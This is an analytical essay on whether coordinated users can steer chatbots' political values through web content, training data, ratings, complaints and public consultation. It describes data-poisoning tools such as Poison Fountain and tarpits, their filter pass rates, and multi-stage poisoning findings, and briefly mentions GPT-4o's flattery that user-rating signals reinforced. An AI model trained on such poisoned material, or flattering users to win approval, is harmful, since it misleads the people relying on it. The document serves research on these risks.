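Demos also describes a tactic in which people place false material on websites that look trustworthy, so that chatbots with web search will rely on it. These audits examined pages that others had already published, so they can't show exactly how much any one page changed an answer. A more direct test would be to ask chatbots the same questions before a page goes online, while it is available, and after it is removed.

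Even a major event can have a data void in some languages. During Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (*LLM grooming, measured*, 2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants that search the web. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share did not rise as the election approached, whereas one might expect a rise if someone had been flooding the web for the occasion. The researchers mainly blame how the assistants retrieve sources. Citations show which pages could have shaped an answer, but not that the assistant endorsed them.

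Retrieval offers the immigration group quick results on narrow questions. If the group publishes a careful page about a new refugee center that no newspaper has covered, a chatbot may repeat the page's account to anyone who asks about the center, which could matter a great deal in a local dispute. The page would have little effect on answers about how many immigrants a country should admit, because it would compete with coverage from every major news organization. The chatbot's account of the center could also change as soon as a local newspaper published its own story. Neither the page nor the story would change the chatbot's general stance on immigration.

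## How laboratories filter and outweigh user data

A group that wants to change how a chatbot generally answers questions about immigration has to influence its training through essays, chats or ratings, and the company controls every step of training. It selects the text, filters it for quality and removes copies. It decides which raters to trust and how much their ratings count. It can have its own models write any amount of extra text and rank any number of answers. It trains the model to follow a written specification and tests the result before release. If the company wants the chatbot to stay neutral on immigration, the group has to get past every one of these steps. Most of the experiments that suggest coordinated users can succeed left these steps out.

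Some of the steps, however, shrink everyone's contribution, which does not by itself weaken the group. Suppose the group supplies a share α of the examples about immigration, and a filter keeps a fraction *s*<sub>g</sub> of the group's examples and *s*<sub>o</sub> of everyone else's. The group's share afterward is

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha\, s_g}{\alpha\, s_g + (1-\alpha)\, s_o}$$

If the filter discards 91% of the group's examples and 91% of everyone else's, a group that supplied 5% of the examples still has 5%. If it keeps the group's examples half as often as other people's, the group's share falls to 2.6%. To reduce that share much further, the company has to identify the group's contributions or add a great deal of its own material.

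### Selecting web text

Developers turn raw web pages into training text with a curation pipeline, a fixed series of filters. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual order in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. The pipeline extracts the main text of each page, identifies the language, applies simple quality rules and then removes near-duplicates. Some pipelines add a classifier, a small model that scores each page.

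The team ran 1,904 pages from Common Crawl through reproductions of three public dataset pipelines. The C4 pipeline kept 15.3% of the pages, FineWeb's kept 8.7% and DCLM-baseline's kept 0.2%. Language explains much of the loss, since the pipelines build English datasets and only 28.1% of the pages were in English. If all the surviving pages were in English, the pass rate for English pages was about 54% for C4, 31% for FineWeb and less than 1% for DCLM-baseline, though the last figure is based on only about four surviving pages.

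At those rates, if Common Crawl collected 1,000 of the group's essays, roughly 540 would reach one training set and fewer than ten would reach another. But the filters would remove essays from the other side too. The group's share of the writing on immigration would shrink only if its essays scored worse than the rest, which is possible if volunteers are competing with professional journalists. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the classifiers favor one side of a political dispute.

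Removing duplicates has a more uneven effect, because campaigns often repeat the same text. One blogger's site in the study served the same generated pages under many addresses, so Common Crawl's 179 copies contained only 55 distinct documents. If 1,000 members of the immigration group posted the same open letter, a developer might keep one copy. But deduplication does not catch every reprint. The scripted Chinese newspaper articles that Waight and colleagues traced still appeared in huge numbers in a finished training dataset.

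According to Zhang and colleagues, companies that run commercial crawlers, including AI companies, publish neither what they fetch nor what they store. The public pipelines are therefore the best available evidence of how companies filter data, but a company's private filters could be stricter, looser or aimed at different things.

### Testing the filters with anti-AI tools

Some people already try to feed bad material to AI crawlers, so Zhang and colleagues could test the filters on real attempts. They began with 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, written between November 2022 and June 2026. Fifteen of the communities oppose generative AI, four support it, two host debates about it, and four discuss AI in general. A language model, which the team had checked against human labels, rated 30.0% of posts as toxic in the 21 communities that oppose, support or debate generative AI, compared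 with 4.4% in the four general ones.

The team then looked for actions against AI. A keyword search for 46 known tools and tactics returned 23,913 posts, and the language model classified 3,312 of them as describing an action. A post qualified if the poster proposed an action, asked how to use a tool or discussed one in detail, so the count doesn't measure how many actions people took. The search also missed most actions that don't involve a named tool, such as opting out of training.

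In the communities devoted to the conflict, 55.8% of the action posts were about crawlers or training data, and most of those were about tools that alter images. Across all communities, only 151 posts, or 4.6%, were about other kinds of data poisoning. People who posted about actions were less likely than others in the same community to post toxic content.

Zhang and colleagues chose three tools that produce text or code. Poison Fountain is a service that generates plausible text and code with deliberate errors for website owners to pass on to visiting crawlers. Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time.

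Poison Fountain is a coordinated effort, but one person does much of the work. Its developer wrote about half of the posts in its Reddit community and announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026. Each version took effect without the website owners who used the service having to do anything. Most other participants promoted the service, discussed it or doubted that it worked.

To find out whether crawlers had picked up such material, the team checked eight web addresses that community members had named as sources of generated pages. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three of them in the first half of 2026: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's homemade tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. In all three cases, the tool's own developer ran the site. An independent website that used Poison Fountain did not appear in the archive. Two sites run by Iocaine's developer,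 which nobody had named on Reddit, supplied another 4,353 documents.

One Nepenthes page also reached a finished training set, FineWeb, which includes Common Crawl's archives up to June 2025. The team searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from two crawls containing 36 Nepenthes pages, and found one of those pages, with nonsense about "the Red Sox against the Dutch." That rate, 2.8%, is close to the 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages that survived the team's reproduction of the FineWeb pipeline.

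The filters were least effective on code. Three members of the team examined 164 of Poison Fountain's code samples and found defects in 66.5%, such as broken logic or calls to functions that do not exist. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed the public pipeline for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Among the examined samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, so the pipeline removed almost none of the errors. The test assumes that someone uploads the code to public repositories, the source of StarCoder2's training data.

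Text fared differently in each pipeline:

| Material | Passed C4 | Passed FineWeb | Passed DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages (imitating web text) | 3.6% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real technical documentation | 55.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages, all languages | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

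Most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation. The FineWeb pipeline removed genuine documentation more often than the imitation, because it filters pages by form rather than truth. Poisoning attacks from earlier research also passed the pipelines about as often as clean versions of the same data. Truth is harder to check automatically. Six language models were given the human auditors' instructions, and their agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect. The humans' agreement with one another was 0.92.

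Filters that miss false statements are even less likely to catch opinions, since a sincere, well-written essay in favor of immigration contains no defect to detect. The study therefore weakens the claim that curation keeps campaigns out of training data, at least for the public pipelines. The team trained no models on the material that passed the filters, so the study does not show that this material had any effect.

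A company could filter out the group's pages more easily by website than by argument. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers use posts in these communities to identify sites that serve generated pages, since members had publicly named all three sites with archived output. If the immigration group recruited in public, the company could read its list of websites too. The developers of TildeOpen did something similar when they excluded the Pravda network.

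### Cloaked images

Artists have tried hardest to make their work resist training. Tools such as Glaze and Nightshade make small changes to a picture that are meant to mislead a model trained on it. Glaze is intended to stop the model from copying the artist's style, and Nightshade is intended to damage the model itself. In research that Zhang and colleagues cite, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced for a chosen prompt. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times within five days of its release.

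Later studies cited by the same team found that the protection weakens when the people training a model adapt to it or apply simple processing to the images. On Reddit, 14 posts in communities that support AI or host both sides also reported a tool or code for removing the protection, or a training test in which it failed.

The artist has to choose a protection method before publishing the picture and can't update it in copies people have already made, while the developer can respond years later. Any campaign that depends on a hidden technical trick has this weakness. The immigration group's essays don't, because any effect they have comes from what they openly argue, and a developer can't remove the argument and still use the essay.

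### Screening raters

Developers also filter ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues write that developers usually drop answers on which raters strongly disagree, or give them less weight. Raters tend to disagree about immigration, so votes about it may be among the first to be dropped or given less weight, whoever cast them.

A developer can also drop raters who seem unreliable. To see what this does, the team used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts into themes and measured each rater's inconsistency within a theme:

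$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of the rater's scores drawn at random}}$$

A value near 1 means that a rater's scores for one theme vary as much as a random selection of that rater's scores. A value well below 1 suggests that the rater has a settled view of the theme.

The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, which helps explain why dropping highly inconsistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The team also simulated panels of five raters, with a cutoff score of 50. Drawing the panels from only the more consistent half, instead of from all raters, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, while drawing them from only the less consistent half changed it on 11.

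A developer that dropped inconsistent raters from this dataset just to reduce noise would also get a stricter standard of harm, so the choice of filter is partly a choice of values. The consistent raters are also not obviously the ones to trust. Someone who carefully judges one question about drugs harmless and another dangerous will have scattered scores on that theme. Ghafouri and colleagues treat consistency as evidence of a genuine preference, but they leave open whether screening for it produces a better reward model.

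They also found that inconsistency is normal. In PRISM, the typical rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar pairs they had rated. One person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers suggest that the answer could seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. The same could easily happen with a neutral answer about immigration. Age, politics and other traits explained very little of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't avoid it by hiring raters with particular traits.

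Screening for consistency could even help a coordinated group. Members who always choose the pro-immigration answer are perfectly consistent. Suppose they cast 10% of the votes on a pair of answers, and screening removes none of them but half of the other raters. Their share rises to

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.45} \approx 18\%$$

In the earlier example, 60% of ordinary raters preferred the neutral answer, and a bloc needed to make up only 16.7% of all raters to give the supportive answer the higher reward. The calculation assumes that the removed raters have the same opinions as those who stay. A company could instead look for accounts that vote suspiciously alike, but honest people with firm opinions on immigration also vote alike.

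Consistency is easier to measure in hired raters than in chatbot users. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater at least 15 to 20 items twice, which adds 5% to 10% to a project's cost. A company can ask employees and contractors to do this, but a user who presses thumbs-down once a month will never provide enough repeated ratings.

### Weighting the ratings

The ratings that survive still have to compete with the company's other reward signals. In the simplest case, the developer adds the signals together with fixed weights:

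$$R = w_{\text{users}}\, r_{\text{users}} + w_{\text{company}}\, r_{\text{company}}$$

Suppose users' ratings have a weight of 0.1, and a company measure that rewards neutrality has a weight of 0.7. If the immigration group gives the supportive answer a lead of 0.5 in the users' reward, it adds 0.05 to that answer's total reward. The company can cancel this without knowing the group exists, as long as its own measure scores the neutral answer a little more than 0.07 higher.

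But if the company's measure gives both answers the same score, users' ratings decide between them, however small their weight. A weight of 0.1 was enough to make Meta's chatbot say goodbye more often, because nothing in the helpfulness or safety rewards discouraged it. Weighting therefore protects a position well only if the company actively rewards it. Adding a new signal can also weaken an existing one, as OpenAI found when a signal from user ratings helped weaken the one that had limited flattery in GPT-4o.

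### Text and ratings that models write

A company can also produce more training data than its users supply. Anthropic says Claude does this using its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Claude generates material that helps later models learn the constitution, conversations to which it might apply, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. According to Fortune (2026), the model also critiques and revises its own answers during training, so the company does not rely solely on human feedback. Anthropic has used versions of this approach since 2023. It does not say how much of Claude's training data is synthetic.

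The low cost of such text is discouraging for the immigration group. At the price Silverbook estimated for machine-written novels, a company would pay about $1,800 for 100 million tokens, the amount that 10,000 volunteers would have to write to cover 50 questions thoroughly. The company could also add the text at whichever stage has the most effect.

Machine-made rankings may matter more than machine-made text. Pairs of answers with contrasting stances are rare in ordinary preference data, but a company can produce them on demand. It can have a model write a neutral answer and a one-sided answer to every question about immigration it can think of, then rank the neutral one higher. If a coordinated group cast 1,000 votes on such pairs and the company added 99,000 rankings, the group's votes would make up 1% of the total.

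Later training can also undo earlier influence. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary preference training almost eliminated behavior planted during fine-tuning, but that planting data at both stages had a much stronger effect.

Users can still affect synthetic data indirectly. The model that generates it was trained on data from the web and perhaps from chats, and it can pass on any political lean it picked up there, as in Liu, Xu and colleagues' distillation experiments.

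### Written specifications

All of this leaves open what the company wants to outweigh users with. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published an answer.

OpenAI's answer is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around the five values listed in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers who build on the models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct them within whatever limits remain.

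In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and found the instruction hierarchy essentially unchanged. Root-level instructions, the highest kind, still come only from the Spec. Many lower-level rules are defaults that users can override in their own conversations.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one of those defaults, the model should approach questions objectively but can take a side when someone asks it to. Any member of the immigration group can therefore get an argument for immigration by requesting one, but this isn't steering because it doesn't change the answer that everyone else receives.

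OpenAI also has a stated reason to distrust approval ratings. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company says that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people need it most. A company that took this seriously would be slow to let a surge of thumbs-up ratings change its model's position on a political question.

The new version drops most of the old guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that some of it, such as instructions to love humanity and be curious, was about more than style. Either way, when a company stops specifying a trait, other influences in training, including users' reactions, may shape that trait more.

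Anthropic's constitution has even broader authority on paper. The current version of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) dates from January 21, 2026, and lists several Claude models among its authors. Anthropic also consulted outside experts and earlier versions of Claude while writing it. The company treats the document as "the final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave, and any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. By that standard, Anthropic would have a fault to correct if users' ratings pulled Claude away from the document.

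OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution's ideals. These documents describe what the companies are aiming for, so finding out whether users have steered a model away from those aims requires testing the model.

### Tests before release

A company that measures its model's political stance can detect the effect of a coordinated campaign without knowing that the campaign took place. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) refers to the company's earlier work on measuring and preventing political bias in Claude. A model that began to favor immigration would presumably do worse on such a measure, and the company could then train it back toward balance, as Liu, Xu and colleagues did with a small model.

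The company can also monitor what users talk about. Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that about 5.75% of US conversations in its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting. If one political conversation in 20 is about immigration, a random million chats would contain only about 2,900 on the subject, so a few thousand members of the immigration group could double the number. But this kind of analysis would also reveal a sudden doubling.

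Tests protect only against changes the company has thought to measure, and OpenAI was not measuring sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o. A broad test of political bias might similarly miss a shift on one narrow issue, such as whether foreign nurses should get visas faster.

### Where users still have influence

A company can outweigh a coordinated group's feedback with synthetic data, machine-generated rankings and a heavily weighted reward for neutrality, because it can keep adding to them until they prevail. This argument against user influence is strong on prominent subjects such as immigration, where OpenAI has already published a default. The group would need the company to train carelessly, test badly or change its mind.

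Web filtering removes much of a coordinated group's writing, but it also removes much of everyone else's, so the balance of opinion in the remaining text may hardly change. Removing duplicates reduces the influence of a group that repeats itself, and blocking by source can remove the group's writing altogether. Screening raters can favor the group if the company looks for consistent raters, or exclude it if the company looks for suspiciously similar ones.

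Users have influence elsewhere because developers want their ratings and their reactions in live tests. These channels have the most effect on matters where the company has no settled position and no test of its own. Many of these matters concern tone, but some involve values. A company may insist that its chatbot present both sides of the immigration debate without caring whether it starts with wages or with refugees. If enough users prefer answers that start with refugees, nothing in the company's other rewards would stop the model from learning to start there.

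## Complaint, boycott and public consultation

An AI company's staff can change a model regardless of what users have put into its training data. They write the system prompt and the behavior specification, set the weight of each reward, and decide which models to offer. A group can try to persuade them by complaining in public or by taking its business elsewhere, and it doesn't need to supply most of the training data or get past filters to do so. Occasionally the company asks people what they want.

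### From complaint to change

How soon a complaint has an effect depends on what the developer decides to change. Staff can rewrite a system prompt within hours, as OpenAI did to curb GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, and restore a withdrawn model within days. A change that needs further training usually arrives with the next version. A new rule in the behavior specification can take longest, since staff have to draft it, agree on it and then train a model to follow it. Any OpenAI employee can propose an edit to the company's specification, the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI lists public feedback among the usual reasons for an edit.

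The system prompt, the quickest of these tools, is of little use to the immigration group. OpenAI has promised never to use ChatGPT's system messages to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose, so it couldn't use them to make the chatbot argue for immigration without breaking that promise. The group would have a stronger case if it could show that ChatGPT already leaned against immigration. OpenAI calls it a serious bug when training teaches a model something that conflicts with the Spec, and it publishes the Spec partly so that outsiders can tell whether a behavior is intended. But fixing the bug would only make the chatbot neutral on immigration.

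If a company reverses a newly announced decision within days and gives the protest as its reason, pressure probably caused the change. To show that the model's answers changed too, researchers would have to put the same questions to the model versions from before and after the reversal.

### The campaign over GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people objected, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. By August 10, chief executive Sam Altman had said GPT-4o would return. He also promised higher limits on GPT-5's reasoning mode and a label showing which model was answering.

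Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*, and said the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep old models. A week after the removal, Business Today's *OpenAI adjusts GPT-5 personality after user pushback, restores GPT-4o for paid users* (2025) reported that OpenAI was also reworking GPT-5's tone. Altman wanted a personality warmer than GPT-5's but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o," according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Revamps GPT-5 Personality After User Backlash*. He was evidently also considering users who disliked the old model.

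The evidence that pressure brought GPT-4o back is about as good as outsiders can get. OpenAI reversed its decision within days and later confirmed that it had acted on feedback from some paying subscribers, who wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth (OpenAI, 2026). The restored access had limits, though. In September 2025 the company acknowledged that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked.

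The evidence on later models is weaker. OpenAI says the same feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, through changes to personality, more help with creative ideas, and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. But it said this while announcing GPT-4o's retirement, when it had an obvious interest in showing that it had listened, and it published no comparison of the models' tone. Users may also have misjudged what they had lost. They called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint across generations of GPT models and, as its title indicates, attributes the difference to something other than empathy.

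None of this shows a change in values as *Value Drifts* measures them. The protesters wanted a particular model and a warmer manner, not different positions on contested issues. The new warmth setting also fails the test of reach, because it affects only the chats of the user who changes it.

### Who protested, and what happened the second time

Two studies examined the people who used the hashtag. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts from just 381 accounts over the first nine days. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Posts that described the change as forced on users were more likely to mention users' rights, though such data can't show that one caused the other.

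Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) followed the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and found 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. An AI model sorted the posts. Among the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. Few posts discussed alternatives. Both studies describe people who chose to post under a protest hashtag, so neither shows what ChatGPT users in general wanted.

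OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Altman had earlier promised "plenty of notice," according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026), but users got 15 days. Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement, well after the successful August protest, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Some business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. GPT-5.1, one of the two models that the feedback had supposedly shaped, left ChatGPT on March 11.

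The number of posts therefore doesn't explain why one protest worked and the other failed. In August, OpenAI had removed a popular model without warning and could restore it cheaply. By January, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure may understate demand, because only paying users could choose the model and OpenAI doesn't say whether the percentage is of all users or only those who pay. If ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, 0.1% would still be 100,000 people, about 16 times the number of accounts in Wu's study. OpenAI also had a reason to resist, since it had listed less emotional reliance on the chatbot among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

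The campaign may have won users longer notice before models are retired. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that in May 2026 the company gave 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice before retiring o3. Users had complained about short notice, but the company does not give those complaints as its reason.

### Leaving in protest

The largest boycott of 2026 began over a military contract. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, citing concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and within hours OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT. In a statement quoted in Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026), the campaign accused Altman of accepting a "corrupt deal" for profit.

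The best measurements come from firms that track app use. According to Sensor Tower figures in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026), US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day on February 28, compared with a typical daily change of 9%. Without the previous day's total, that percentage can't be converted into a count of people who left. The jump came two weeks after GPT-4o's retirement, so the contract is the more likely cause.

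New downloads of ChatGPT changed less. They fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows* adds that they had risen 14% on Friday. Sunday's level was therefore only about 6% below Thursday's:

$$1.14 \times 0.87 \times 0.95 \approx 0.94$$

Claude gained far more than ChatGPT lost on this measure. Its US downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days and exceeding ChatGPT's for the first time. Claude also took first place in Apple's US App Store.

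QuitGPT's own figure of more than 1.5 million participants is much less informative because it includes people who shared a message or signed up on the website, as well as those who canceled, according to FeedBagel's *"QuitGPT" Boycott Movement Gains Momentum as Users Protest OpenAI's Military Deal*. The same page reports that uninstalls rose 132% year over year in April and 413% in May. If those secondhand figures are right, people were still leaving months later, although an app that has gained many users in a year will have more uninstalls anyway.

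OpenAI's response mostly addressed presentation and safeguards. WrittenlyHub's *1.5 Million Users Are Quitting ChatGPT* reports that Altman called the deal's timing "opportunistic and sloppy" and said the contract included "technical safeguards" against abuse. He faced pressure from employees as well as customers, since more than 600 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position. The Trump administration pushed the other way, labeling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026).

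The boycott targeted a contract, not the model's opinions, and there is no sign that it changed how ChatGPT answers questions. A boycott over a chatbot's stance on immigration would face a further difficulty because the people who left, like data strikers, would stop supplying the ratings that favored their side.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Companies have also asked members of the public to help write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which has run public assemblies on AI, to draft a constitution for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*) recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. They accepted only people who had read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because participants in earlier trials without this filter had submitted confused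 and irrelevant statements.

Participants voted on proposed rules such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things," and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and off-topic statements, which left 275.

The software then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. It scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

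$$\text{consensus}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid A, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B, s)$$

Suppose 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 72% of all participants then support it, but its score is only 0.36. The researchers kept statements that scored at least about 0.72. A statement with equal support in both groups needs around 85% agreement in each to reach that score, and one that everyone in the larger group supports still needs about 72% of the smaller one. They chose this cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

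A rule that the chatbot should support immigration would almost certainly fail this test. Participants proposed that an AI should put the common good before individual rights, and also that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither statement passed, while rules about balance did better. About half of the public constitution's content overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people.

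To test the result, Anthropic trained two small versions of Claude that differed only in the constitution another model used to compare each version's answers during training. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports no significant difference between them in language skills, mathematics, helpfulness or harmlessness. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the improvements for disability and physical appearance were among the largest. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer.

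The two models had similar political leanings. Both gave answers closer to those of liberals than of conservatives, although the public's rules asked for balanced information. One possible reason is that the consensus rule had removed everything the two groups disagreed on. Anthropic also trained both models on the same questions, some of which had little to do with the public's principles, and said this was probably a mistake.

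The experiment shows that rules written by ordinary people can measurably change a model, at least when the developer cooperates fully. The team doubted that it could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to judge answers instead of writing rules. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 questions on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preferences, this figure partly measures agreement with the model rather than with the Model Spec.

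Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned these into proposed edits, which then went to internal review. OpenAI says proposals to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed. It did not show participants the final wording.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, reproduces one edit that OpenAI adopted and two proposals that it did not:

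| Subject | What OpenAI decided | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive political content for a broad audience | Clarified that ChatGPT may write it on any political topic, including a specific politician or party | The old wording was less explicit |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, though many participants wanted it | Risk of individualized targeting on a large scale |
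| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, though a large share of participants wanted it | Safeguards needed more work |

The adopted edit concerns only what ChatGPT will write on request, so it doesn't give the chatbot a position of its own. OpenAI had already agreed in principle with allowing erotica for adults, so if the company eventually does, the survey will be at most part of the cause.

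In January 2026 OpenAI published a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which used the same participants' criteria for what a good answer to each of 986 questions should do or avoid. For most questions, the researchers condensed these into four popular, compatible criteria. When a new group of people and some of the original participants compared new answers, they preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. GPT-5 models met roughly two of the four criteria on average. The researchers offer the scores as a way to diagnose models, not as a target that OpenAI has committed to meet.

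One question asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Under the condensed criteria, a good answer gives evidence and thorough arguments on both sides, and a proposal that the model take a clear, one-sided stance got a negative rating. If people felt the same way about immigration, the company would come out of a consultation with a public mandate for the neutral answer the group was trying to change.

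### Pressure compared with consultation

Complaint favors people who organize, while a representative survey largely cancels that advantage. A few thousand committed users can fill a hashtag with complaints and attract reporters. If the same movement made up 1% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of its members, and they couldn't recruit others into the sample. This protects everyone else from a loud minority, but it also gives a coordinated group little chance of steering a model through consultation.

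A company may have another reason to discount complaints about a chatbot when users have grown attached to it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. On that view, some of the pressure to keep GPT-4o came from the qualities OpenAI wanted to reduce. Dismissing the whole movement for this reason would be unfair, because many members objected to losing a tool they relied on or had paid for.

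Consultation deals with values more directly, since participants can state a principle and the company can train on it. But the company chooses the participants and questions and can reject their answers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that major companies have explored such methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them. Claude's constitution places Anthropic above operators and users. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, objects more broadly that such a thorough document can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them.

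Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose in *Living constitutions* that the public have a continuing role, an idea intended for publicly funded national models. A deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. For contested provisions, the constitution would record both the majority's and the minority's wording and give them equal standing. The immigration group could then get its view into the document without defeating its opponents, though whoever trained the model would still decide how the model handled the disagreement.

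In the team's simulations, the constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held three quarters of the seats on the deliberative body. An organized group would therefore do better to compete for seats than to flood the process with proposals.

Beltoft and colleagues also insist that organizers say whether participants' input is advisory or binding. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave its participants a binding vote. OpenAI did disclose proposals it had rejected despite public support, so campaigners who want one of those changes can cite the company's own survey and demand a better reason for the refusal.
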